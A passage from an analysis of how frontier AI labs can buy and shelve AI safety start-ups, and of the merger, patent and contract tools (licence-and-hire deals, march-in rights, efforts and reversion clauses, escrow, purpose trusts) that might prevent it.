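A lab can avoid merger notification, whatever the price of the deal, if it doesn't buy the company. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* explains that the duty to notify applies only to purchases of voting shares or assets. An exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally does not. Hiring people is not a purchase of shares, so Anthropic's deal for the Humanloop team probably needed no filing if Anthropic's account of it is right.

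In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million for access to the models of Inflection, a chatbot developer, and hired most of its staff. The FTC opened an investigation into whether the two companies had arranged the deal to avoid merger review. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI that August. In a letter to the two agencies, the US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) describe the Microsoft deal and later ones as mergers in all but name.

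Google's deal with Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, turned out better for customers. OpenAI had reportedly been in talks to buy Windsurf, but in July 2025 Google made a $2.4 billion deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence, both co-founders and members of the research team. For a couple of days, the remaining employees seemed likely to be left in a shell company. Then Cognition, a competing start-up, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, whose technology was still worth buying because Google's licence was non-exclusive. Tech Brew's *Windsurf drama shows how poaching is a new norm for AI deals* also reports an innocent explanation, that such deals let a company absorb a team much faster than a full acquisition would.

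To shelve the technology, a buyer would need an exclusive licence, which is more likely than a non-exclusive one to require merger notification. A non-exclusive licence would be enough only if the buyer hired everyone who could maintain the product and no company like Cognition took it over.

Meta's deal with Scale AI in June 2025 differed in that Meta also bought 49% of the company, for more than $14 billion, as well as hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The stake reportedly carried no voting rights, which would have kept it outside the notification rules. Warren and colleagues report that within weeks Scale cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. By December there had also been pay cuts, and one investor compared the company to a "gutted fish". Much of the damage came because Google and other customers no longer trusted Scale and left.

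Scale isn't a safety company, and nobody has shown that Meta wanted it to shrink. The episode still matters for companies that test several labs' models, because a large investment by one lab could ruin such a business by driving away the other labs, even if nobody closed it. Section 7 could apply to such an investment, since it covers "any part" of a company's shares, and Guideline 11 deals with minority stakes. But an authority would have to show that the stake itself harmed competition, and an obvious defence would be that the customers chose to leave.

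The US agencies have started to respond. In January 2026 FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the FTC could examine talent deals even if the companies had not filed a merger notification, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). In March the agency's top antitrust official said such deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). An existing regulation requires the agencies to disregard any arrangement that companies adopt to avoid the notification law, and to judge the deal by its substance.

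The FTC and DOJ's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) asks whether new rules should explicitly cover deals that leave a start-up "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies had seen an increase in unreported deals of this kind. They were also worried about convertible securities, which let an investor put in a large sum now and report it only when the securities turn into voting shares.

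Such a rule will be difficult to write because companies hire from one another and license software every day. Davis Polk's *Antitrust Agencies Request Public Comment* (2026) warns that a loose definition could produce a flood of filings about ordinary business. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wants the agencies to explain first why their present powers are not enough. In June the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the agency had become better at spotting these deals before they closed but was still studying whether its present powers were enough.

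### The inquiry into Nvidia and Groq

The clearest test may come from a chip deal. Groq designs processors for running trained AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion, while the senators' letter gives $20 billion.

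The Justice Department began investigating shortly after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, the New York Times reported in September 2026. The department wants to know whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid review. An Nvidia spokesperson called the deal an example of the American system "working as designed". No outcome appears to be public yet.

The Justice Department has a hard case to make. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the question under antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Groq still exists and can license its designs to others. Stanciuc adds that all this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

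The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. The maximum penalty for failing to notify, originally $10,000 a day, has risen with inflation to more than $53,000. A year at that rate would come to about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid. A fine of that size would do little to discourage future buyers, but a ruling that such deals require notification would affect all of them.

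### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission can block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition, but its thresholds for reviewing one depend on sales. Even under the lower of its two main tests, the buyer and the target normally each need more than €100 million in EU sales, and few safety companies come close to that. Such a test can miss important deals. Blankertz and colleagues give the example of Google's purchase of DeepMind, which the Commission never reviewed.

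National authorities can refer some deals below the EU's merger review threshold to the European Commission. The EU's highest court restricted this in September 2024, when it ruled in a case about the cancer-testing company Grail that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. After the ruling, seven countries withdrew their requests for the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The Commission had considered the deal a merger in substance, so it escaped review because of the threshold, not because of its licence-and-hire structure.

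Some countries, including Italy and Denmark, have since used or gained powers to call in deals below their normal thresholds, which they can then refer to the Commission. The Commission is encouraging them to do so for acqui-hires, according to the law firm Torys (2026). The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Amazon, Microsoft and Google to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital companies of any size. A frontier lab has this duty only if the Commission has designated it a "gatekeeper" under the Act.

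British law gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) more scope to review deals. It can review one if the target's UK sales exceed £100 million, or if the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service and the deal increases that share. Since January 2025 it can also act when one company has a 33% share and UK sales above £350 million, provided the other has some connection to the UK, even if the two don't compete. Parliament added this test partly to catch killer acquisitions, and it fits a hyperscaler's purchase of a small safety company. Amazon and Microsoft each have roughly 30–40% of the UK cloud market, so either might meet the test.

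The CMA has also shown that it will treat a licence-and-hire deal as a merger. It reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 and decided that a team of employees, along with their know-how and a licence, could amount to a business changing hands. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The CMA could easily clear a deal for a safety start-up with few customers for the same reason. It normally has only four months after a deal closes and becomes public to open a full investigation.

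### Why an unused American patent still counts

If the authorities allow a purchase and the buyer shelves a patented method, the buyer can probably still sue anyone who uses it in the United States. The leading case is *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1908. Eastern owned a patent on a machine for making self-opening paper bags but had never used the machine. It evidently preferred to keep its old machines running, much as Arrow's model would predict. When Continental built a machine that infringed the patent, Eastern asked for an injunction ordering Continental to stop.

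The Supreme Court rejected Continental's argument that a company that would not use an invention should not be able to keep it from others. It held that a patent is a right to exclude, which the owner can enforce without using the invention. The Court left open whether a judge might refuse an injunction in a future case to protect the public. In 1988 Congress strengthened the owner's position by providing that refusing to use or license a patent is not misuse.

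*eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) weakened the owner's main weapon. Until then, a patent owner who won an infringement case could expect an injunction almost automatically. The Supreme Court ruled that the owner must first show four things:

- it has suffered harm that cannot be undone;
- money would not be adequate compensation;
- an injunction would be fair, given the hardship to each side;
- an injunction would not damage the public interest.

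An owner that fails the test keeps its patent but usually has to accept payment from the infringer. The Supreme Court, citing *Continental Paper Bag*, also rejected the opposite rule, that an owner who doesn't use a patent can never get an injunction.

Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), patent owners that sell no products have usually found injunctions hard to get. Owners that compete with the infringer still tend to get them, sometimes even when they don't sell the patented product. A hyperscaler that shelved a patented guardrail could therefore argue that infringers were taking customers from its own guardrails. A lab that shelved an interpretability method would have trouble identifying any lost sales, and the public interest in safer AI would count against it. *eBay* therefore helps most with tools that don't compete with anything the buyer sells, which is where merger law helps least.

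Relying on this is still risky for a start-up, which would have to use the method first and defend itself in court afterwards. A company that infringes knowingly may have to pay up to three times the normal damages. The law may also be moving back in favour of patent owners. In 2025 the Justice Department and the US patent office urged a Texas court to recognise that patent owners who make no products can suffer harm that money does not repair.

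### Licences without the owner's consent

Many other countries allow a compulsory licence, which lets someone use a patent for a fee even if the owner objects. The Paris Convention, the main international treaty on patents, permits such licences to prevent "failure to work" an invention, meaning failure to put it to use. Applicants must wait until three years after the patent's grant or four years after its filing, whichever is later. The owner can defeat the application by giving a legitimate reason for not using the invention.

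In Britain, an applicant for a compulsory licence can argue that the patent owner isn't meeting demand on reasonable terms, or that its refusal to license is blocking an important technical advance. Indian law also lets people apply if the owner isn't working the invention in India. India granted its best-known compulsory licence in 2012, to a company that wanted to make a cheaper version of Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar. Such licences are rare everywhere, and the best-known cases concern medicines, where the need is obvious. An applicant seeking a licence for a shelved AI monitor would have to prove demand for a product that may never have been sold.

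A foreign licence also gives no right to use the invention in the United States, so it would not help with patents like Fortanix's, which are all American.

The closest American equivalent covers inventions made with federal research money. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or company can own a patent on such an invention, but the agency that paid for the work keeps "march-in rights". These let the agency require the owner to license the invention to someone else if the owner isn't taking effective steps to put it to practical use, or if health or safety needs are going unmet. The rights also apply to a later buyer of the patent, so a lab could not escape them by buying a university spin-out.

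No agency is known to have forced a licence in this way since the law took effect, and several have refused requests to do so, mostly about drug prices. In August 2025, during a wider dispute between Harvard and the government, the Commerce Department told Harvard that it was starting the march-in process over the university's patents. Federal agencies have an easier option for their own work, because they can use any invention made with federal money without paying. They can also use other patented inventions, because the owner can claim compensation but cannot stop them. A government laboratory that tests AI models could therefore adopt a shelved method, but it could not pass that right on to commercial developers.

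### When no market is harmed

The hardest case is a tool that has no competitors or customers and that none of the buyer's rivals needs. Suppose a lab pays $80 million for the start-up in the earlier example, which has a patented lie detector for AI models but has not yet sold anything, and then shelves the patent and the code.

The lab would not have to notify the US authorities. If they learned of the deal anyway, they would need to identify a market in which it had harmed competition. They could argue that the start-up was about to create a market, but a court would want evidence of likely customers and of other companies that would have competed for them. British and European authorities would have much the same problem, whatever their thresholds. A merger authority could do more if the lab kept the tool for itself and its rivals needed it, because withholding it would be foreclosure,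 which can harm competition between the labs. The merger case is weaker if the lab doesn't use the tool at all, even on its own models.

March-in rights fit this case best because they depend on whether the owner is using the invention, not on competition. They would apply only if federal money had paid for the invention, and an agency would have to complete a march-in, which none is known to have done. Compulsory licences could also apply even if competition were unharmed, in countries where the start-up had patented the method and the applicant could meet the local conditions. In the United States, another developer could use the method without permission and hope that a court would order a royalty instead of an injunction.

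Like SAIL's licence, all three would make only the patented method available to others. A skilled team could probably rebuild a lie detector from a good patent description, but it could not rebuild an evaluation company's test tasks, which are secret and have no patent to license. Neither merger law nor patent law gives the public a right to see unpublished test results.

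## Contract and ownership terms that guard against shelving

Founders who worry about shelving can use contracts to fill some of the gaps in merger and patent law. Before a sale, they can give other people rights that a buyer must respect, or give someone a veto over the sale. In the sale contract, they can require the buyer to use the technology or return it. Sale contracts are usually private, so some safety companies may have used these terms without outsiders knowing.

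### Open-source release

The buyer of an open-source program can stop releasing new versions, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Promptfoo's code is under the MIT licence, so outsiders could keep developing it if OpenAI stopped.

The two most common permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, differ mainly on patents. The MIT licence doesn't mention them. It allows people to use and sell the software, and many lawyers think this implies permission to use any patent the software needs, but the courts have not settled how far that permission extends. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes code expressly grants a free patent licence covering the contribution.

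| Question | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a buyer withdraw code already released? | Not in practice | No |
| Can users rely on the owner's patents? | Probably, but the licence doesn't say so | Yes, where the released code needs them |
| What happens to a user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent? | The licence has no rule | The user loses its patent licence |
| Does the licence let others write a different program that uses the patented method? | No | Generally not |

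Apache 2.0 is therefore safer for a company with patents, such as HiddenLayer. But it covers the released software, not every use of the idea behind it. A company that wants everyone to be able to use a patented method needs to make a separate promise about the patent.

Protect AI released its ModelScan scanner under the Apache 2.0 licence and its LLM Guard filter under the MIT licence before Palo Alto Networks bought the company.

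A buyer determined to shelve open-source code would hire its maintainers, keep their new work private and let the public version go out of date. It could also put later versions under a stricter licence. When HashiCorp did this in 2023 with Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computing, users continued developing the last open-source version as OpenTofu. Several companies paid for that work because they depended on Terraform. A specialised test for deceptive behaviour might have too few users to support a similar effort.

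Open release also doesn't suit secret test tasks, which would lose much of their value once published.

### Patent pledges and networks

A company can also promise not to sue over its patents, or join a group whose members license patents to one another, such as the Shared AI License Foundation. Four older schemes show that the protection these arrangements give depends heavily on their wording.

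| Scheme | What the patent owner promises | Would it help if a lab bought the company and shelved a patented method? |
|---|---|---|
| LOT Network | Other members get a free licence if the patent passes to a company that lives mainly from patent lawsuits | Not while the lab keeps the patent |
| Open Invention Network | Members can use one another's patents in Linux and related open-source software | Only in software on the network's list |
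| Defensive Patent License | Anyone who offers all their own patents on the same terms gets a free licence | Yes, for those who join |
| Innovator's Patent Agreement | The owner won't use the patent to attack others unless the inventor agrees | Yes, unless the inventor agrees or an exception applies |

LOT Network, which Google and several other companies founded in 2014, offers by far the least protection against shelving, because it is meant to protect members from companies that buy patents to sue, and frontier labs aren't such companies.

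The Innovator's Patent Agreement, which Twitter introduced in 2012, fits the problem best. The company that owns a patent promises not to use it offensively in lawsuits without the inventor's consent. The promise stays with the patent when the company sells it, so it binds the buyer too. The buyer gives up little, because it can still use the patent against a company that sues first. The weak point is the inventor's consent, since the inventor may work for the buyer after the sale.

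No AI safety company is known to have used any of these four terms. The terms would not require a buyer to develop a method, nor would they give anyone the method's code.

### Public benefit status and purpose trusts

Most American start-ups are Delaware corporations. Directors who sell an ordinary Delaware corporation for cash generally have to seek the best price reasonably available. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a wider public purpose, so they can more easily justify accepting $80 million from a buyer that will keep a safety tool on sale instead of $100 million from one that won't.

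Goodfire has described itself as a public benefit corporation. Among the labs, Anthropic is one too.

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that public benefit corporation status changes much, because courts already give ordinary directors broad freedom to consider safety if they can plausibly link it to long-term value. That argument is weaker for a cash sale, after which the shareholders have no long-term stake in the company. Even then, the status only permits directors to turn down a higher bid. A majority of shareholders can normally vote to drop it, and customers and the public can't sue to enforce it.

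A purpose trust goes further by holding shares for a stated purpose instead of for people who want a return, and its trustees vote accordingly. The clothing company Patagonia put all its voting shares into one in 2022. Anthropic has a related arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees have extensive control over the company. No independent safety company is known to have set up such a trust.

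Trustees with formal control may still give way to pressure. Weiss argues that investors, founders and suppliers of computing power all have informal influence, and that even trustees who put the public first may yield if the company would otherwise fail. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adds employees who own shares to the list of those with influence. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, but Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated within days. If the trustees of a safety company blocked a sale that would make its researchers rich, the researchers could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did.

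The Harvard chapter also describes a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales of why well-meaning shareholders sell to bad buyers. In a company with thousands of shareholders, each knows that one vote won't decide a takeover, so each feels free to take the money. This is less of a problem in a start-up with a dozen shareholders, where everyone's vote counts. However, venture capital funds have to repay their own investors and may feel unable to refuse a good price.

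Outside control also makes it harder to raise money. Weiss considers this drawback too great for most AI start-ups, and a small testing company would have less bargaining power with investors than OpenAI or Anthropic had.

### Special shares and drag-along terms

Founders who can't afford a trust can create a single special share whose owner must approve any sale. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave a foundation a small stake with this power in 2018. No AI safety company is known to have done the same.

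Venture capital investors usually insist on the right to veto a sale of the company. This offers little protection against shelving because they are more likely to use the veto to get a better price. If one of the investors is a frontier lab, it might use its veto to keep a rival from buying the company.

Investors also commonly require a drag-along term, which forces every shareholder to accept a sale once certain groups have approved it. Suppose a safety company's founders own 40% of it, and the term requires approval from the board and from the holders of most of the investors' shares. If both approve a lab's offer, the founders must vote for it and sell on the same terms, even if they expect the lab to close the product. Many drag-along terms also waive shareholders' right to ask a court to set a fair price, and Delaware's Supreme Court enforced such a waiver in 2021.

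A founder can ask for an exception to the drag-along clause, so that no shareholder can be forced into a sale to a frontier lab or hyperscaler without the special shareholder's approval. The exception should also cover exclusive licences and sales of the company's main assets, and any change to it should require the special shareholder's approval. Even then, a lab can hire the staff and take a non-exclusive licence, and no share right will keep the company running if enough of the staff want to leave.

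### Efforts clauses in the Delaware courts

An efforts clause, like the one in Questcor's contract for Synacthen, usually accompanies milestone payments, which are parts of the price that the buyer owes only if the product reaches agreed goals. These terms are common in sales of drug and medical-device companies, but no AI safety company is known to have obtained them. Three recent Delaware cases show how much protection the terms give.

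In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots. It paid $3.4 billion at closing and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. J&J was already struggling to develop its own surgical robot, Verb, and Auris's leaders worried that Verb would compete with their main project, iPlatform. So they negotiated a strict clause that required J&J to put the same effort into Auris's robots as into its own "priority" devices. J&J also couldn't act to avoid a milestone payment, or count the payments as a cost when making business decisions.

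According to Justice LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, J&J instead began a contest between iPlatform and Verb within days of closing, which took more than 80 Auris employees away from their planned work. After iPlatform won, J&J merged the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the combined team, although its own forecast showed a year's delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot seemed to be worth less than the two separate ones, the finance chief pointed out that the figures improved once they included the effect on the milestone payments. By the end of 2021, J&J had "effectively shelved" iPlatform, and it never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

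Fortis Advisors, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued in 2020. In 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, awarded just over $1 billion. It took each missed payment for iPlatform and multiplied it by the chance of success that the two companies had expected at the time of the sale:

(75% × $400 million) + (80% × $750 million) = $900 million

The rest was interest and damages for fraud, because J&J's chief executive had described another milestone as almost certain while concealing a patient's death in a related study.

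In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld most of this but reversed the ruling on the first milestone. The contract had tied that payment to one kind of regulatory approval, which the Food and Drug Administration stopped offering for such robots after the sale. The judges held that the sellers could have foreseen this and asked for wording to cover it. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, attribute $300 million of the original award to that milestone. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that won the case, puts the final judgment at about $811 million, which presumably includes further interest.

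Johnson & Johnson probably didn't buy Auris to shelve its surgical robot, iPlatform, since J&J's internal documents called the purchase a "fail safe" in case Verb failed. But iPlatform never reached surgeons despite the contract clause, and the sellers got money only more than five years after they sued. An AI safety tool would be obsolete after a delay that long.

In the lawsuit, the two sides produced more than 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses for 78 days before the trial. Outsiders who suspect shelving usually lack this kind of evidence, and an efforts clause gives the sellers a way to obtain it.

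In the second case, Alexion bought Syntimmune, which was developing a drug for autoimmune diseases, in 2018 for $400 million and up to $800 million in milestone payments. The contract required Alexion to put as much effort into developing the drug as a similar company would for seven years. AstraZeneca bought Alexion in July 2021, having promised its own shareholders $500 million a year in savings, and Alexion ended the drug programme that December. Alexion blamed trial data, although two experts had found no safety concern in them. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2024) ruled in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* that Alexion had broken the efforts clause and also owed $130 million for a milestone the drug had already reached.

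In a later opinion, Zurn (2025) awarded another $180.9 million for the seven remaining milestones, weighting each payment by its chance of success. The second, for example, was worth $120 million and had a 71.5% chance, so it contributed $85.8 million before a reduction for early payment. The sellers had asked for every milestone in full, about $755 million with interest, because their contract also banned actions meant to avoid the payments. Zurn refused, calling the difference a windfall. The final judgment was still unsettled in August 2026, when Zurn (2026) ruled on how to deduct about $12 million that the sellers owed Alexion over faulty drug supplies. No appeal ruling appears to be public.

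The buyer won the third case. Cephalon bought Ception in 2010 for $250 million, plus up to $400 million in milestone payments. Half of the milestone money depended on approval of Ception's antibody for asthma, and half on its approval for an inflammation of the oesophagus. Cephalon's later owner, Teva, got the asthma treatment approved and paid the $200 million. Cephalon had abandoned the oesophagus treatment in 2011, after a trial failed and the regulator rejected several proposals.

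In *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2024), Vice Chancellor Glasscock held that Cephalon had met its contractual duty to make the efforts of a company with similar resources. The contract otherwise gave it complete discretion. Glasscock read this to mean that Cephalon didn't have to act against its own interests and could count the milestone payments among its costs. When the sellers objected that this gave them little protection, he replied that they could have bargained for more. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025).

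| Buyer and target | Paid at the start | Possible milestone payments | Efforts required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J&J and Auris | $3.4 billion | $2.35 billion | As for J&J's own priority devices | Sellers won about $811 million |
| Alexion and Syntimmune | $400 million | $800 million | As a similar company would make | Sellers won $310.9 million before interest and deductions |
| Cephalon and Ception | $250 million | $400 million | As a similar company would make | Buyer won, having already paid $200 million |

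*Earnouts* (2024) points out that the Alexion and Cephalon contracts both gave the buyer discretion and that larger drug companies later bought both buyers. The outcomes differed largely because Cephalon had strong evidence that its treatment was failing, while Alexion changed its mind soon after its new owner demanded savings.

A clause like Cephalon's would be dangerous for a safety company because, if a monitoring tool made a lab's products slower and more expensive, the lab could argue that any sensible company in its position would drop the tool. J&J's clause is a better model because it compares the buyer's efforts with those it puts into its own important projects. But a buyer can still comply by working on a use that doesn't threaten its own products, much as Mallinckrodt did with Synacthen.

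### Why milestone payments can backfire

Milestone payments give a buyer an extra reason to shelve the product, because the buyer avoids the payment if the product never succeeds. In the earlier example of a killer acquisition, the buyer would end up with 95 if it developed the start-up's product and 100 if it shelved the product. Suppose the sellers agree to receive 8 of the price only when the product launches, and that the product is certain to launch if the buyer tries to develop it.

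| Terms | Buyer develops | Buyer shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole price paid at closing | 95 | 100 |
| 8 paid on launch, no efforts clause | 87 | 100 |
| 8 paid on launch, efforts clause fully enforced | 87 | 92 |
| Whole price paid at closing, technology returns to the sellers if unused | 95 | 60 |

These figures exclude what the buyer pays at closing. Without an efforts clause, the milestone payment of 8 raises the gain from shelving from 5 to 13. A perfectly enforced clause only brings the gain back to 5, because Delaware courts award sellers only what they could have expected to receive. The buyer then pays the 8 either way and still prefers to shelve. Legal fees and embarrassing documents make shelving less attractive, but a large company may accept both.

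Returning the technology is much more effective. If the sellers get it back in working order and compete, the buyer ends up with 60, so it would rather develop the product. The possibility of return also lowers the most the buyer would pay from 40 to 35, but the sellers would accept anything above 20, so the sale can still go ahead.

### Reversion clauses

A reversion clause returns rights to the seller or licensor if the buyer doesn't use them. Book contracts often have one, which lets the author reclaim the rights if the publisher lets the book go out of print. The clause resembles the government's march-in rights, except that the seller or licensor decides whether to use it. No AI safety company is known to have included one in a sale.

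The wording of the trigger matters most. If the clause applies when the buyer "stops using" a tool, the buyer can avoid it by running the tool once a month on an old model. A better trigger is one that outsiders can check, such as customers having been unable to buy the tool for a year. The J&J case shows the risk of tying the trigger to a particular product or procedure that may disappear.

The buyer could also return the technology in poor condition. After two years without updates, a set of guardrails would miss most new attacks. The clause should therefore cover the buyer's improvements, recent test results and documentation, and should let the sellers rehire their former staff. Buyers will resist handing over improvements, especially if they have mixed the acquired code with their own.

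### Licences back and code escrow

Founders can instead keep a licence to use the technology after they sell it. This is easier to enforce than a reversion clause because the founders don't have to prove that the buyer has stopped using the technology. However, the buyer of a business usually makes the founders promise not to compete for several years, which could prevent them from using the licence. Courts enforce such promises more readily in a business sale than in an employment contract. To avoid this problem, founders could give the licence to a nonprofit or a university, or negotiate for the promise to end if the buyer closes the product.

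Code escrow protects customers by having the company deposit its source code with an independent agent, who releases it if an agreed event occurs, such as bankruptcy or the end of maintenance. With escrow, Neptune's customers who ran the software on their own machines might have been able to maintain it after the shutdown. Customers of a hosted service would also need the code that sets up its servers and people who know how to run the service.

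Source code deposited in escrow goes out of date unless someone checks it, and many agreements let customers use the code only for their own maintenance. A buyer can also offer customers a discount to sign a new contract without escrow. No AI safety company is publicly known to have used a licence back or escrow in a sale.

### What DeepMind's founders obtained

The best-known conditions in an AI sale come from Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of their technology, and obtained a promise that nobody would use it for military or intelligence purposes. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a written agreement would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built.

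Google never said who was on the board, which reportedly met only once, in 2015. DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

The ban on military work did not last either. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That December, the US Defense Department gave its staff access to DeepMind's Gemini. It isn't public whether the founders released Google from its original promise.

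Google's purchase of DeepMind shows why promises need someone independent to enforce them, although DeepMind wasn't a safety company and Google didn't shelve its work. The founders had become Google employees, and customers and the public had no rights under an agreement they had never seen, so Google had little to fear if it let the conditions lapse.

### Terms for an imaginary evaluation company

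Suppose a company with 20 employees tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It owns the software that runs its tests, 3,000 secret test tasks, five years of results and two patents. It has also nearly finished a critical report on a lab's newest model, which its contract allows it to publish. The same lab wants to buy it, and would pay up to $100 million:

- $50 million for the staff;
- $25 million for using the software, tests and results on its own models;
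- $15 million for keeping them from rivals;
- $10 million for freeing the staff from work for other customers.

The founders could ask for these terms. The figures are invented, but they show where the costs come from.

| Asset | Term | Reduction in the lab's highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Software and patents | Release the code under Apache 2.0, and promise not to attack anyone with the patents | $5 million |
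| Secret tests and past results | Give a nonprofit a copy and a permanent licence to use them on any developer's models | $10 million |
| Service to other customers | The lab keeps the service open for three years, or all rights pass to the nonprofit | $10 million |
| Staff | The founders may leave and compete if the lab closes the service | $5 million |
| Critical report | The company publishes it before the sale closes | None, unless the lab wanted to suppress it |

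With all five terms, the lab would pay at most $70 million. If the founders could make $40 million by staying independent, both sides would still gain from a sale at any price between the two. The founders should ask for the full price at closing, because milestone payments would give the lab a reason to let the service fail. If the lab insisted on paying $20 million later, and the founders had an 80% chance of receiving it, that part would be worth only $16 million to them.

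Publishing the report costs the lab nothing in this example because it wants the company for other reasons. If keeping the report unpublished had been worth another $25 million to the lab, it would have been willing to pay up to $125 million, and early publication would have cut that to $100 million. If the lab suddenly lowered its offer over that one term, the founders would have good reason to question its motives.

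The nonprofit's copy of the tests is the most important protection. Other labs may refuse to let a rival's subsidiary test their models, so the acquiring lab could keep the service open as promised and still lose every outside customer. The nonprofit could continue testing other labs' models. It should also have the right to enforce the sale terms in court, since the founders will be working for the acquiring lab and the former shareholders will have been paid.

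The founders should arrange the open-source release and the nonprofit's licence before any offer arrives, ideally before they raise much money. Investors with a drag-along right would have little reason to accept $30 million less once they had seen the higher price.

Early action also matters because the lab could hire all 20 employees instead of buying the company. The promises about outside customers and the founders' freedom to compete would then never take effect. The public would still have the code, and the nonprofit could still run the secret tests if it had staff who knew how.
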